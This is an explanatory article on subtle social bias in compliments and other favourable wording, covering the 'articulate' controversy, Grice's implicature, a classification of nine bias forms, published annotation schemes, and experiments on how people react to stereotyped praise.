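# Subtle social bias in language: stereotypes in praise and other favourable wording, and how reading by hand reveals them

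## What makes a favourable sentence biased?

Subtle social bias in language is wording that treats social groups differently, or implies a stereotype about them, without slurs, insults or open hostility. Some of it is praise. The best-known American example is a white speaker calling a Black person "articulate". Black Americans have objected to this for decades, while others have defended it as simply a compliment. Researchers now look for similar sentences in computer-generated text.

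In a 1996 routine, the comedian Chris Rock complained that white people kept remarking how well Colin Powell spoke, at a time when Powell was being discussed as a possible president. Rock asked how they had expected Powell to sound. Alim and Smitherman, two scholars of language, retell the routine in an essay on the theme of their book *Articulate While Black*, which follows the same compliment through Barack Obama's rise. In early 2007 Joe Biden, then competing with Obama for the Democratic nomination, described him as "the first mainstream African-American who is articulate and bright and clean". President George W. Bush called Obama articulate the same week. Biden said on television that he had meant to pay a compliment. But Clemetson (2007) pointed out in *The Racial Politics of Speaking Well* that Obama had been president of the Harvard Law Review, and it would have been far stranger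 if someone with that record could not speak well. People used the word again in 2020, when Kamala Harris was nominated for vice president. Alim and Smitherman (2020) objected in *Of Course Kamala Harris Is Articulate* that describing her that way signals that you think most Black people are not articulate.

The critics heard a claim that most Black people are inarticulate, although nobody in these exchanges said so. Philosophers of language have a fairly exact account of how this can happen.

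### From the compliment to the belief behind it

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice gave the name implicature to what a listener concludes from the fact that a speaker said something, beyond the literal meaning of the words. In one of his examples, someone asks a speaker how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and the speaker answers that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has not literally accused the friend of anything. But the remark about prison seems irrelevant to the question, and the listener has no reason to think that the speaker has stopped trying to be helpful. The remark makes sense if the speaker thinks the friend might be tempted to steal, so the listener concludes that the speaker does think so. The listener relies on an expectation that Grice put as the maxim "Be relevant". People assume that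 a remark has some point, and when they cannot see the point they look for one.

Now suppose that a manager at a law firm comes out of a meeting with a new Black colleague and says, "She's so articulate." A listener might reason like this:

1. Literally, the manager has said that the new lawyer expresses herself easily and clearly. That is praise, and it may well be true.
2. Why was it worth saying? Lawyers talk for a living, and anyone would have taken this for granted.
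3. The remark has a point if the manager was surprised, that is, if he had expected her to speak less well.
4. He has only just met her, but he can see that she is Black. The low expectation probably came from a belief that Black people do not usually speak well.

Anna Perez, a former communications adviser to Condoleezza Rice, summed up all four steps when she told Clemetson that people who use the word mean "articulate ... for a black person". *Racial Microaggressions in Everyday Life* (Sue, Capodilupo and colleagues, 2007) lists the compliment in a table of everyday slights, with the message the psychologists think it carries, that it is unusual for someone of your race to be intelligent. That message goes one step further than the reasoning above, from speech to intelligence, and a listener need not take that step.

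The belief in step 4 is a stereotype, a widespread belief that a social group has some trait, which people apply to its members because they belong to it. Someone who assumes that an elderly neighbour cannot work a smartphone is applying one. The manager who calls the Black lawyer "articulate" is praising the lawyer as an exception to an unfavourable stereotype. *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful*, a review of the psychological research, defines positive stereotypes as subjectively favourable beliefs about social groups. People rely on one when they ask an Asian colleague for help with a maths problem because Asians are supposed to be good at maths. A friendly sentence can draw on either kind of belief, so it helps to ask whether it praises the person as typical of the group or as an exception to it.

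If the manager says the same words about a white lawyer, the reasoning fails at step 3. The listener knows of no common belief that white lawyers speak badly, so she takes the remark as ordinary praise or supposes that this lawyer was unusually eloquent. Calling a three-year-old "articulate" is simply informative, because few three-year-olds talk in clear sentences. The word has the same dictionary meaning in every case. The bias depends on how the word relates to the person and to what the speaker seems to have expected of that person. For the same reason, "tough" can carry a similar undertone when it describes a female executive, a parallel that Clemetson draws.

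Linguists call a group marked if people mention its identity, and unmarked if people treat it as the default and leave it unmentioned. Newspapers have been far more likely to write about "women surgeons" than "men surgeons". A speaker who calls a Black person "articulate" does not mention race, but the listener can supply the missing words "for a Black person". Hardly anyone would say "articulate for a white person". Michael Eric Dyson, a professor of humanities whom Clemetson interviewed, made the same point, that people assume white speakers are articulate without being told.

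Other subtly biased remarks can be analysed the same way. "You speak good English" is a compliment to a visitor who has been taking lessons, but an Asian American who grew up in Ohio is likely to infer that the speaker took her for a foreigner. Sue and colleagues interpret the remark as "You are not American."

### How secure is the inference?

Inferring a stereotype from a single favourable remark is not very reliable. An implicature, which is what a speaker implies without stating, comes from the act of saying something, so the remark can be true while the listener's conclusion is false. Speakers can also cancel an implicature. "She's the most articulate lawyer I've heard in thirty years" gives the listener a different reason for the remark, so the listener doesn't turn to race to explain it. Grice added that several explanations may fit the same remark equally well, in which case what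 the speaker implied is indeterminate.

Defenders of the compliment have mostly replied that the person praised really does speak well. A columnist in National Review (2007) granted that there was "ample truth" in the complaint, but answered that Powell simply is articulate. A reader who commented under Alim and Smitherman's essay argued that Obama speaks exceptionally well even by the standard of presidents. If so, the praise was worth saying whatever the speaker thought of Black people in general, and step 3 has an innocent answer. This reply works better for a famous orator than for a junior lawyer. The New York Sun's *On Being Called Articulate* made a different argument. It conceded that Biden meant "articulate" for a Black person, but traced the expectation to common attitudes about Black English and bad grammar, which people also hold about Southern white speech. This argument is about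 where the low expectation comes from, and it still accepts that the expectation exists.

Punctuation also affects the meaning. Dean Mills, who ran the University of Missouri's journalism school, noticed that Biden pauses before "who is articulate" on the recording. Mills told readers of the Columbia Journalism Review that without the pause, Biden seems to be saying that no earlier African-American candidate was articulate or bright. With it, he calls Obama the first mainstream African-American candidate and then praises him. The pause takes the slight out of the literal meaning, but a listener can still wonder why those adjectives came to mind.

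Psychologists have tested the general mechanism, though with shopping and restaurants rather than with praise. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, had people read that John went grocery shopping and "paid the cashier!" Readers tended to conclude that John does not usually pay. The effect was much weaker without the exclamation mark or some other sign that the speaker was making a point of it. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, ran a larger study, with 575 participants and very short dialogues. When people read that Anahita thanked her boss "and hey, guess what, she meant it!", they rated her as less likely to mean it in general. When they read the plain "She meant it", they rated her as more likely to. The suspicious reading was also stronger when it put the person in a bad light, which suggests that backhanded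 compliments may work in a similar way.

A remark may not need emphasis to make people wonder why it was made. In *Why are you telling me this?*, Rees, Reksnes and Rohde (2026) found across four studies with 777 participants that people also look for a reason behind a flat, trivial remark such as "the library walls are blue" (perhaps the walls used to be another colour). They do so more when the speaker knows the place and doesn't talk much.

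Listeners also differ a good deal. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analysed 1,056 written responses to 24 short stories like the cashier one. In half of the responses, the reader concluded that the event was unusual for the person. In 43.3%, the reader took the remark at face value, and in the remaining 6.7%, the reader noticed the suggestion but rejected it. The share of readers who drew the inference ranged from about 15% to 71% across the stories.

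These experiments tested what people conclude about an individual, John or Anahita. None tested whether people extend those conclusions to a whole race. Still, the results make it plausible that "She's so articulate!" will strike readers differently from a passing "articulate" halfway down a reference letter, and that two careful people can disagree about either.

Opinion on the compliment is split in much the same way. In the *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey* of 2,300 Americans by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 56% of Black respondents and 63% of Latino respondents said that telling a member of a racial minority "You are so articulate" is not offensive. But 68% of Black respondents found "you are a credit to your race" offensive, auttered compliment that mentions race explicitly and so leaves the listener much less to infer. Offence is only a rough guide to bias, since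 a person can notice the undertone without taking offence, but the figures suggest that not everyone hears "You are so articulate" as an insult.

### One sentence or a set of sentences

People who argue about the word "articulate" often confuse two questions. One is whether a particular sentence is biased, which depends on what a reader may fairly infer from that wording about that person. The other is whether a set of sentences treats groups differently, and answering it requires comparing sentences about different groups.

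William Kennard, a former partner at a Washington law firm, told Clemetson that in the early 1990s the firm's written reviews of Black job applicants almost always contained the words "articulate and poised". The reviews of white applicants were so different that Kennard raised the contrast with the other partners. He said that everyone who got an interview there was articulate, but his colleagues seemed struck by it only in the Black applicants.

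In a hypothetical example, a firm has reviews of 100 equally well-spoken applicants, 50 Black and 50 white. The word "articulate" appears in 40 of the reviews of Black applicants and 5 of the reviews of white applicants. All 45 sentences are true, and a fair-minded reader who saw only one of them would find nothing to object to, or would have at most a faint suspicion that the reviewer could easily answer. The bias is in the gap between 80% and 10%, which no single review shows. A reader with one file also can't tell what the reviewers wrote about the white applicants instead, which may have helped those applicants more in getting hired.

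Sue and colleagues observe that a person can usually explain away a single slight with a reason unrelated to race, and that the recipient is left wondering whether it happened at all. A comparison can settle some of that doubt. Teachers College's *Why would a woman be offended by a compliment to her husband* tells of a Black father whom a white onlooker praised for playing with his children, while white fathers playing nearby got no praise from anyone. Without that comparison, the remark would just seem nice. Clemetson advises white speakers to make the comparison in their heads, and not to make "articulate" their main praise for a Black person if they wouldn't for a white person of similar talent.

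Real-life sets are hard to judge because real people differ. Another reader, commenting on Alim and Smitherman's essay, compared two quotations from the general manager of the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team. He credited one new manager with "energy, passion and leadership" and introduced a later one as "a bright and articulate guy". The reader invited others to guess which one is Black. The contrast is telling, but it is only one pair, and the two men may have had different strengths.

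Studying language models avoids much of this difficulty. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then writes text in reply to a user's request, called a prompt. Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) note in *BiasTestGPT* that the training text is mostly uncurated, and that models reproduce and sometimes amplify its social biases. A researcher can ask a model for the same job reference a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name or stated race. Because the applicants don't exist, none can have been more eloquent than another, so a steady difference in wording has to come from the change of identity. The researcher also doesn't have to decide whether the model was "surprised" by an applicant, a question that Grice's analysis raises about human speakers and that has no clear answer for software.

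Using many test sentences also makes chance results less likely. Much of the earlier testing relied on a few sentences that researchers wrote by hand, and Kocielnik and colleagues warn that such a small sample can lead to a wrong conclusion or miss a bias. They had ChatGPT write 7,236 sentences for testing other models, on topics including gender, race, age and health.

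## What forms does subtle bias take?

"Articulate" conveys bias by praising a person as an exception to an unfavourable stereotype. Bias can also appear when a journalist writes about people with pity, or when a manager praises women for kindness and men for intelligence. Researchers have published several lists of such patterns, but none covers them all. The working classification below has nine forms. A reader can spot some of them in a single sentence, but others only by comparing texts about different groups.

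### Compliments that rest on a belief about the group

In the simplest form, a speaker applies a positive stereotype to one person, as in "You're Asian, so could you check my sums?" The colleague may be bad at arithmetic, and the speaker has not checked. The psychology paper *True and Moral by Repetition* gives examples about whole groups, such as "Elderly people are wise" and "Mexicans are fun-loving". These sentences can pass as harmless because they contain only praise and because the speaker can usually think of real people who fit, such as a wise grandmother.

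Praise can signal surprise, as in Johnston and Nadal's (2010) example of an African American person "being told with surprise" that he or she is very articulate. Some compliments state the comparison, as in "For a female, you've got backbone". The linguistics blog Language Jones argues in *Refining "Microaggression"* that people can identify a slight unambiguously only when the sentence's structure contains it. The phrase "for a female" brings in a separate standard for women, and the speaker can't easily take it back. Calling someone "articulate" is harder to challenge because the speaker can always answer that he meant only what he said.

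Praise can also rest on a lower standard. People judge a member of a stereotyped group against what they expect of that group, which the social psychologist Monica Biernat calls shifting standards. Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* explains that adjectives allow this. "Very aggressive" has no fixed meaning, so people may use it for a woman who is no more aggressive than a man they would call assertive.

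Comparing praise with numerical estimates can reveal that people are using different standards for different groups. In *Failure and Shifting Standards*, Villicana, Fabros and colleagues summarise earlier research on maths: people may call the same performance "better" when it comes from a woman, yet guess that she has a lower average grade in the subject. Suppose that a boy and a girl both score 65 on a test. Their teacher calls the girl "really good at maths" and the boy "fine", then predicts 66 for her final exam and 72 for his. Someone who read only the comments would think that the teacher rated the girl more highly.

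Men sometimes face the lower standard. Grantome, a database of research grants, has a summary of Biernat's research that uses verbal ability as an example. People who believe that women are better with words will expect more of a woman, so a man can earn "good" for speech that would go unremarked from her. Adjusting a standard is often reasonable. According to an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, nobody should mark seven-year-olds and college students alike. But people adjust their standards all the time, so they may not notice when they do it for race or gender.

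Praise such as "She's really good!" can come from surprise or from a lower standard, and the two are easy to confuse. A surprised speaker may think the person is excellent by anyone's measure, while a speaker with a lower standard may not, which matters a good deal to someone hoping for a promotion.

### Kind words that set people apart

Patronising warmth treats people as objects of pity, rescue or admiration because of their situation. Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, collected many cases from news stories. One reads "They also have the right to love", which sounds generous but implies that the right is the writer's to give. Another describes a woman whose "mom is disabled and living with her gives her strength".

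Stories that call disabled people "inspiring" are one form of subtle bias. A stranger who tells a man in a wheelchair that he is an inspiration for doing his own shopping is admiring something the stranger would not notice in anyone else. Such remarks seem harmless because the speaker means well, and in a charity appeal the pity may even raise money. Sad facts alone do not make a text patronising. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues exclude plain descriptions of harsh conditions, so a report that a family has slept in a car for three weeks would not count.

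Exotic or heritage-centred description presents a person mainly through ancestry, costume or an unusual look. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked language models to describe imaginary people. In one description, an Asian woman has eyes that "seem to hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry". In another, a Middle Eastern person's eyeliner is "a nod to ancient Egyptian royalty". The description of a white man, produced by a similar prompt, says that his pale skin reddens if he isn't careful with his sunscreen, but doesn't mention his ancestry.

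This kind of writing can pass as respect for a culture, and many people proudly bring up their own heritage. It becomes a problem when heritage crowds out other details about a person, such as their job, sense of humour or football team. Scholars call it othering when a writer describes people mainly by what sets them apart from an assumed norm, and essentialism when a writer treats a group's members as sharing a fixed inner nature. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists exoticism and "benevolent bias" among the harms that a positive tone can hide.

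Writers may also mention strength or independence only when describing groups stereotyped as lacking it, as in "Fatima is a strong, independent Muslim woman." Cheng and colleagues found that one model's descriptions singled out women as "independent" and Black people as "powerful". They explain the effect with Grice's maxim of relevance: a reader who sees "independent" only in descriptions of women will wonder why it needed saying. The writer may be trying to correct the stereotype, and need not be surprised like the person who says "articulate". But he still describes Fatima by reference to the stereotype, while he describes her brother by his job and hobbies. Readers can miss this because the sentence contradicts the stereotype and so seems harmless.

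### Differences that only a comparison reveals

Some writers praise different groups for different virtues. A manager might call the women on a team "supportive" and the men "brilliant". Each compliment can go unchallenged because it may well be true, and few people object to being called supportive.

Sports commentary is a good place to look for subtle bias because commentators describe many people doing the same job. Rada (1996) examined five football games and found that commentators praised nonwhite players more for their bodies and less for their minds. Merullo, Yeh and colleagues (2019) studied the same question in *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts*, using 1,455 broadcasts from 1960 to 2019. In YouTube's automatic captions, they found 267,778 mentions of 4,668 players. Crowd workers used photographs to label 2,720 players as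 white or nonwhite, and the researchers labelled the rest. A program then searched the words around each mention for 121 positive and 125 negative terms.

The positive words most strongly associated with white players included "calm", "cool" and "smart". Those for nonwhite players included "speed", "gifted", "natural", "beast" and "athletic". But players of different races often play in different positions. Only about 5% of running backs are white, and much of their job is to run fast with the ball. A commentator who praised every running back for speed would therefore produce a racial gap even if they treated all running backs alike.

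Merullo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for quarterbacks, the players who direct the attack. White quarterbacks were still called "cool" and "smart", and nonwhite quarterbacks were still called "athletic" and praised for their "speed". However, "brilliant" and "awareness" also appeared on the nonwhite list, so the split between body and mind was not clean. Quarterbacks also differ in style, and if the nonwhite ones ran with the ball more often, commentators had a reason to talk about their speed. The researchers suggest comparing quarterbacks who performed similarly, which would be a much better test. They had too few examples to repeat the comparison for other positions. Some uses of "beast" also came from a player's nickname, "Beast Mode". The study makes a racial pattern in praise quite plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from race.

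Omission is harder to see, because the biased part is missing. Many stereotypes are mixed, such as the belief that a group is friendly but not very bright. A speaker who says only "They're so friendly" has left out the negative half. In *Stereotyping by Omission*, Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) first tested this with descriptions of individuals. They had 120 college students read about a fellow student called Pat, then rate from 1 to 6 how likely they were to say various things about Pat to a casual acquaintance. When Pat was kind but made many unintelligent comments, "nice" scored 5.50 and "nice but stupid" scored 2.10. When Pat was intelligent but unkind, "smart" scored 4.94 and "smart but mean" scored 3.47. But the students did not make up compliments when Pat was both unkind and unintelligent.

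In a second experiment, 96 students who were not Black read about a Black Pat. For the kind but unintelligent version, the rating for "nice but stupid" was 1.57 with an acquaintance, 2.04 with a close friend and 2.89 in the students' private thoughts. "Nice" stayed above 5 throughout. So the students withheld some of the unfavourable impression they held privately. Bergsieker and colleagues also compared the two experiments and found that students were less willing to voice the mixed description when Pat was Black, although they warn against relying heavily on a comparison across separate studies.

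Researchers compared surveys about ten ethnic and national groups, spread over 75 years. As norms against prejudice grew stronger, people dropped the negative parts of the stereotypes and kept the positive and neutral ones. If people once called a nation ignorant and passionate, they might now call it only passionate, without having decided that it is intelligent. Some of the change may reflect a real decline in prejudice, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult to measure. The omission seems harmless because everything the speaker says is pleasant and sincere, and a polite person with no hidden opinion would say the same thing.

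The last form is grammatical. Suppose Priya and Tom each stay late to help a new colleague. Their manager writes that Priya "is caring" and that Tom "helped a colleague with a report". Both sentences are true and kind, but "is caring" describes a lasting trait, while "helped" describes what Tom did one evening. The manager has used more abstract wording for Priya, whose behaviour fits the stereotype of women. Readers rarely compare verbs with adjectives, so the difference is easy to miss.

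In 1989, Anne Maass and colleagues studied this kind of wording among supporters of rival teams in an Italian horse-racing festival. Supporters used more abstract terms to describe good behaviour by their own side and bad behaviour by their rivals. That result was about team loyalty, but later research found that people also use more abstract wording for behaviour they expect from a group, which is the finding that applies to Priya.

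### Six published schemes

The existing schemes cover parts of this ground, and what each leaves out mostly follows from what its makers needed it for.

Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed the warmth and competence model in 2002 to explain the content of stereotypes. In this model, people judge a group's warmth by whether it means well, and its competence by whether it can carry out its intentions. *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* lists examples of the four combinations. People tend to see the elderly as warm but incompetent, and pity them. They see the rich as competent but cold, and envy them. They admire their own group as warm and competent, and feel contempt for homeless people, whom they see as neither. The model explains patronising warmth well, and it suggests what a speaker may have left out of a pleasant remark. But it describes beliefs rather than sentences,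 so it doesn't cover surprise, grammar or talk of ancestors. Athletic ability also doesn't fit neatly under warmth or competence.

Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published their account of hostile and benevolent sexism in 1996, with a questionnaire to measure both. Hostile sexism is open antagonism towards women. Benevolent sexism is the favourable but restrictive view that women are purer than men, complete men's lives and need men's protection. Someone who agrees that men should cherish and protect women scores higher on the benevolent scale. The account covers favourable traits, protective warmth and the division of virtues between the sexes, but not bias based on race, disability or anything else other than sex. Because the questionnaire measures attitudes, a reader can't use it to judge whether a particular sentence is biased.

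Sue and colleagues, writing for therapists, drew on psychological research and personal stories about race to define three kinds of racial microaggressions, which are brief everyday slights that may be unintentional. Microassaults, such as using a racial epithet, are deliberate. Microinsults, such as "You are so articulate", demean someone's racial identity, often without the speaker knowing it. Microinvalidations, such as praising an American-born person's English, deny a person's experience or belonging.

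Within these kinds, Sue and colleagues list nine themes, including assumptions about intelligence and crime. Many of their examples involve no praise, and some involve no words, such as a shopkeeper following a customer around. The scheme works well for compliments that imply something about intelligence or foreignness. It is little help with omission, abstract wording or differences between sets of texts, because it deals with one encounter at a time.

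Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, adapted the idea so that computers could search for such remarks. They began with 2,934 posts from a website where people report microaggressions, along with the context and how the remark made them feel. Three annotators identified four themes in the posts. They each labelled 200 posts to test their agreement, which was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then divided another 1,100 posts among themselves to label.

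Half of the 1,300 posts fell under a theme that covers stereotyped traits, which Breitfeller and colleagues explicitly allow to be positive, such as "strong". Examples from this theme include "For a female, you've got backbone" and "There's fighting, for you boys, and romance, for you ladies". The other themes cover institutional bias, remarks that explain away unequal treatment or play down people's experience of it, and othering.

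Remembered remarks may differ from what people write, so the researchers also searched Reddit. They expected men and women to disagree about how offensive a gender-based slight is. Crowd workers imagined that they had written a post, read a real reply to it and rated the reply's offensiveness on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the ratings to train two programs, one to predict disagreement between the genders and one to predict offensiveness. They checked 120 of the posts that the programs helped to find and counted 13 microaggressions (10.8%), against 6 in 200 random posts (3%). Six of the 13 came from the disagreement program and seven from the offensiveness program, so looking for disagreement was no better than looking for offence.

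Stereotyped traits appeared in 53% of 59 sampled posts about gender that recalled earlier remarks, but they were rare among the 19 microaggressions from Reddit, most of which objectified women. Many of those came from forums aimed at men. The search method may also have contributed, because it was unlikely to find a gentle compliment that offended nobody. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) later compared remarks with recollections directly in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, and checked their labels with Black participants.

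Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, wanted programs to explain what a post implies about a group. For example, a reader infers from "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" that women are less qualified. The researchers collected 44,671 posts, including 2,011 from Breitfeller and colleagues' work and thousands from joke forums and hate sites. Three crowd workers answered questions about each post and wrote out the implied stereotype in a short sentence.

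This is the closest of the six to the reasoning a listener goes through on hearing "articulate". But workers reached the questions about groups and stereotypes only if they had marked the post as possibly offensive. A worker who took "She's so articulate" as a compliment would never be asked what it implied. Any form of bias that fits in one sentence could in principle be recorded, but the mildest examples are the most likely to be missed.

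Pérez-Almendros and colleagues built *Don't Patronize Me!* to help programs detect condescension towards vulnerable people in the news. They collected 10,637 paragraphs from 20 English-speaking countries, using ten search terms such as "refugee", "disabled" and "homeless". Two annotators read every paragraph, and a third settled outright disagreements. Of these paragraphs, 995 counted as patronising.

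The seven categories come in three groups. "The saviour" covers writers who offer help from above or present a small charitable act as the answer to a deep problem. "The expert" covers writers who make unsupported assumptions about people or tell them what they need. "The poet" covers metaphor, pity and a category called "the poorer, the merrier", which presents hardship as making people happier, stronger or more admirable. Inspiring stories about disability fit this last category. Annotators placed only 64 of the 3,554 passages they marked in it, but they agreed on it about as well as on any other. The scheme leaves out most praise for people who aren't in difficulty, so it usually wouldn't cover a compliment to a Black lawyer or an Asian engineer.

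The table shows how the schemes correspond to the nine forms. "If offensive" means that annotators would record the stereotype only after marking the text as possibly offensive.

| Form | Warmth and competence | Hostile and benevolent sexism | Sue and colleagues | Breitfeller and colleagues | Sap and colleagues | Pérez-Almendros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable trait assigned by group | yes | women only | yes | yes | if offensive | partly |
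| Praise that signals surprise | no | no | yes | yes | if offensive | no |
| Praise against a lower standard | no | no | no | partly | if offensive | no |
| Different virtues for different groups | partly | women and men only | no | partly | if offensive | no |
| Patronising warmth | yes | women only | no | no | if offensive | yes |
| Exotic or heritage-centred description | no | no | partly | partly | if offensive | no |
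| Omission | partly | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Strength mentioned only for some groups | no | no | no | partly | if offensive | partly |
| More abstract wording | no | no | no | no | no | no |

### One sentence with several forms

Suppose a hospital newsletter introduces a new nurse like this: "Despite a hard childhood, Denise is remarkably well spoken, and she has the quiet strength of generations of Black women."

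"Remarkably well spoken" signals surprise that Denise speaks well. The writer assigns her quiet strength, a favourable trait, because of her group, and the mention of generations behind it shifts the introduction towards her heritage. Her hard childhood may be included to make readers pity and then admire her, which would be patronising warmth, or because Denise asked the editor to include it.

Other labels have to be judged against the rest of the newsletter. If the white nurses also have "quiet strength", the phrase looks like the editor's habit. If their profiles cover intensive-care experience and research, while Denise's includes nothing about nursing, the editor has given different virtues to different groups. Rereading can't show whether the editor has a low opinion of her work but left it out.

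Two careful readers could therefore reasonably choose different labels for this sentence. Denise's introduction would need at least three labels. Breitfeller and colleagues let annotators give one post several labels, and Pérez-Almendros and colleagues let theirs mark several passages in one paragraph.

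## What do people infer from a stereotyped compliment, and does it harm them?

Denise, the nurse in the hospital newsletter, may be pleased with her introduction but also wonder what else the editor believes about Black women. Her new colleagues will form an impression of her from the same sentence, and she will probably never hear what it is. Psychologists have studied both kinds of reaction in experiments, where they can change one remark and keep everything else the same. To study lasting effects on health, they have mostly had to rely on correlations, which do not establish the cause.

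### What the person praised suspects

Siy and Cheryan (2013), in *When Compliments Fail to Flatter*, paired Asian American students with a white partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner divided two tasks between them and gave the student the one that needed maths. With some students, the partner explained the choice by saying that "all Asians are good at math". These students were angrier and more annoyed than those who got the same task without the remark, and their answers suggested that they felt the partner had seen only their race. Women who heard that women are nurturing reacted similarly.

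The same two psychologists later ran five more experiments on what people think such a speaker has left unsaid. In one, 82 women imagined meeting a man who was either recruiting volunteers for a children's hospital or working as a zookeeper at a petting zoo. In some versions, he said that women are "really nurturing" or "really gentle". The women then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought he saw them as spineless, gullible, fussy and so on. The average rating was 3.62 with the compliment and 2.34 without it.

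This gap was 1.22 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. But 3.62 is still below the middle of the scale, so on average the women suspected, without being sure, that the man looked down on them. They were more willing to call him sexist, a rating that rose from 1.50 to 4.19.

The results were much the same when 206 Asian Americans imagined a classmate making remarks such as "I know Asians are typically good at this stuff." Their suspicion that the classmate also thought them cold, cheap or bad at driving averaged 3.73 with the compliment and 2.37 without it.

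A live experiment with 97 Asian American students tested whether people react to a stereotyped compliment simply because they dislike having their race brought up. A white partner either said "I know all Asians are good at math" while handing over a maths task, or said "I'm White, and you're Asian" while filling in a form. Students suspected further stereotypes more after the compliment (2.87 against 2.38). That gap of 0.57 standard deviations is about half the size of the one in the imagined scenes, although the comparison was also stricter. Tone seems to matter too. The researchers excluded the sessions of one extra partner because she had delivered the line as a joke, and including them weakened the effects.

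The suspicion also depends on which group the speaker names. In another of the experiments, 106 Asian American men imagined hearing praise of either Asians or men. Those who imagined praise of Asians, such as "Asians are ambitious", were more likely to suspect that the speaker thought them bad at English or at driving, while those who imagined the same praise of men were more likely to suspect that the speaker thought them arrogant or aggressive. A general dislike of people who make sweeping statements wouldn't explain this difference.

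If recipients object to the negative beliefs they infer from a compliment, they should object less when the speaker denies those beliefs. The researchers showed 116 Asian Americans a questionnaire that a white person had supposedly filled in, rating Asian Americans highly for maths, intelligence and hard work. Some participants could see that this person had also denied that Asian Americans are antisocial, bad drivers and bad at English. They rated the person's prejudice at 2.06, compared with 3.44 among participants who didn't see the denials. The inferred negative beliefs probably explain some of that difference, but the denials are also direct evidence of goodwill, which would lower the rating anyway.

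These experiments are good evidence that Americans often resent an outsider's open compliment to their group and suspect that the speaker also holds worse beliefs about it. They are weaker evidence about "She's so articulate", because nearly all of the speakers named the group, which that remark does not do. Praise such as "you did really well for a woman" is an intermediate case. Garcia and colleagues found in 2006 that it made women angrier than the same praise without "for a woman".

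Onlookers from outside the group being praised may see nothing wrong with a stereotyped compliment. In 2008 Alexander Czopp had Black and white participants judge a friendly conversation between a Black man and a white man. When the white man complimented Black athletes, Black participants liked him less and thought him more prejudiced than when he didn't, but white participants liked him just as much. An editor who checks a newsletter by whether it offends him may therefore miss compliments that offend the people they describe.

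### Who minds, and who doesn't

Members of a group also disagree about favourable stereotypes of it. Oyserman and Sakamoto asked Asian American students in 1997 about the label "model minority", the idea that Asian Americans are an especially successful and law-abiding group. Of these students, 52% reacted negatively and 26% positively. Some people adopt favourable beliefs about their own group. By about age nine, girls tend to believe that reading is for girls, and Black children tend to believe that sport is for Black people, while rejecting unfavourable beliefs about their group. This may give people in low-status groups some pride and protection.

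Culture also matters. Siy and Cheryan found that the remarks provoked more negative emotion in American settings than in East Asian ones. Cheryan's laboratory at the University of Washington explains that Americans feel such a remark denies their individuality. People who grew up thinking of themselves mainly as members of a family or community may mind less. Devon Proudfoot and colleagues similarly explained that women may dislike praise for being caring or cooperative because of a Western desire for autonomy. In *Women resent compliments about communality at work* (2022), Proudfoot warns managers that complimenting women for being collaborative may backfire.

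Who is speaking also matters. "We Black women are strong" from a friend at church is a different remark from "You Black women are strong" from a white manager. In most of the experiments, the praise came from someone outside the group, so the results may not apply to praise within a group.

### What other people conclude

Bergsieker and colleagues found that speakers with a mixed impression of someone tend to voice only the favourable half. In *The innuendo effect*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske (2012) tested whether listeners infer the half left out. They asked 139 students to imagine choosing a fourth member for a group, either to work on a class assignment or to go travelling. Some students read that two friends who had met a candidate called Pat paused and said, "Well, Pat seems like a very nice, sociable, and outgoing person". Others read that Pat seemed "very smart, hard-working, and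 competent", or only that Pat had made a very positive overall impression. The students then rated how their friends saw Pat on a scale from 1 to 7.

Students rated Pat's competence at 4.18 when the friends had praised only Pat's niceness, and at 5.02 after general praise. They rated Pat's warmth at 3.84 when the friends had praised only Pat's ability, and at 4.98 after general praise. These inferences also affected the choice for the class assignment, where students rated Pat as a possible member at 3.96 after praise for niceness alone and at 5.26 after general praise.

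The listeners may have reasoned as Grice described. Someone who asks about Pat as a partner for an assignment wants to know whether Pat can do the work, so if the friends mention only Pat's personality, they may have nothing good to say about the work. However, the nice Pat's score of 4.18 is near the middle of the scale, so students took this Pat for average rather than incompetent. The general praise probably also raised expectations of everything about Pat, which would widen the gap. Every version began with a pause and "Well", which sounds a little ominous. Because all the versions shared this opening, it can't explain the differences on its own, but it may have made narrow praise sound worse than it would in a letter.

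Kervyn and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger for women, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they repeated the experiment with 102 students and called the candidate Ryan or Molly, the effect did not differ reliably between the two. They then showed the students' written descriptions of Ryan and Molly to 161 adults. In the class-assignment version, adults rated Molly's competence at 3.78 if the writers had heard only that she was nice, and at 5.40 if the writers had heard general praise. For Ryan the ratings were 4.74 and 4.57. So the descriptions passed on the doubt about competence for Molly but not for Ryan. In the travel version, where the doubt was about warmth, there was no such difference. All the adults in a condition read the same 9 to 16 descriptions, so one or two memorable ones, such as a student's comment that Molly was "bubbly, talkative and has trouble paying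 attention", may have had a large influence.

A referee who writes three paragraphs about a woman's kindness and none about her work could therefore keep her from getting the job, even if every sentence is sincere.

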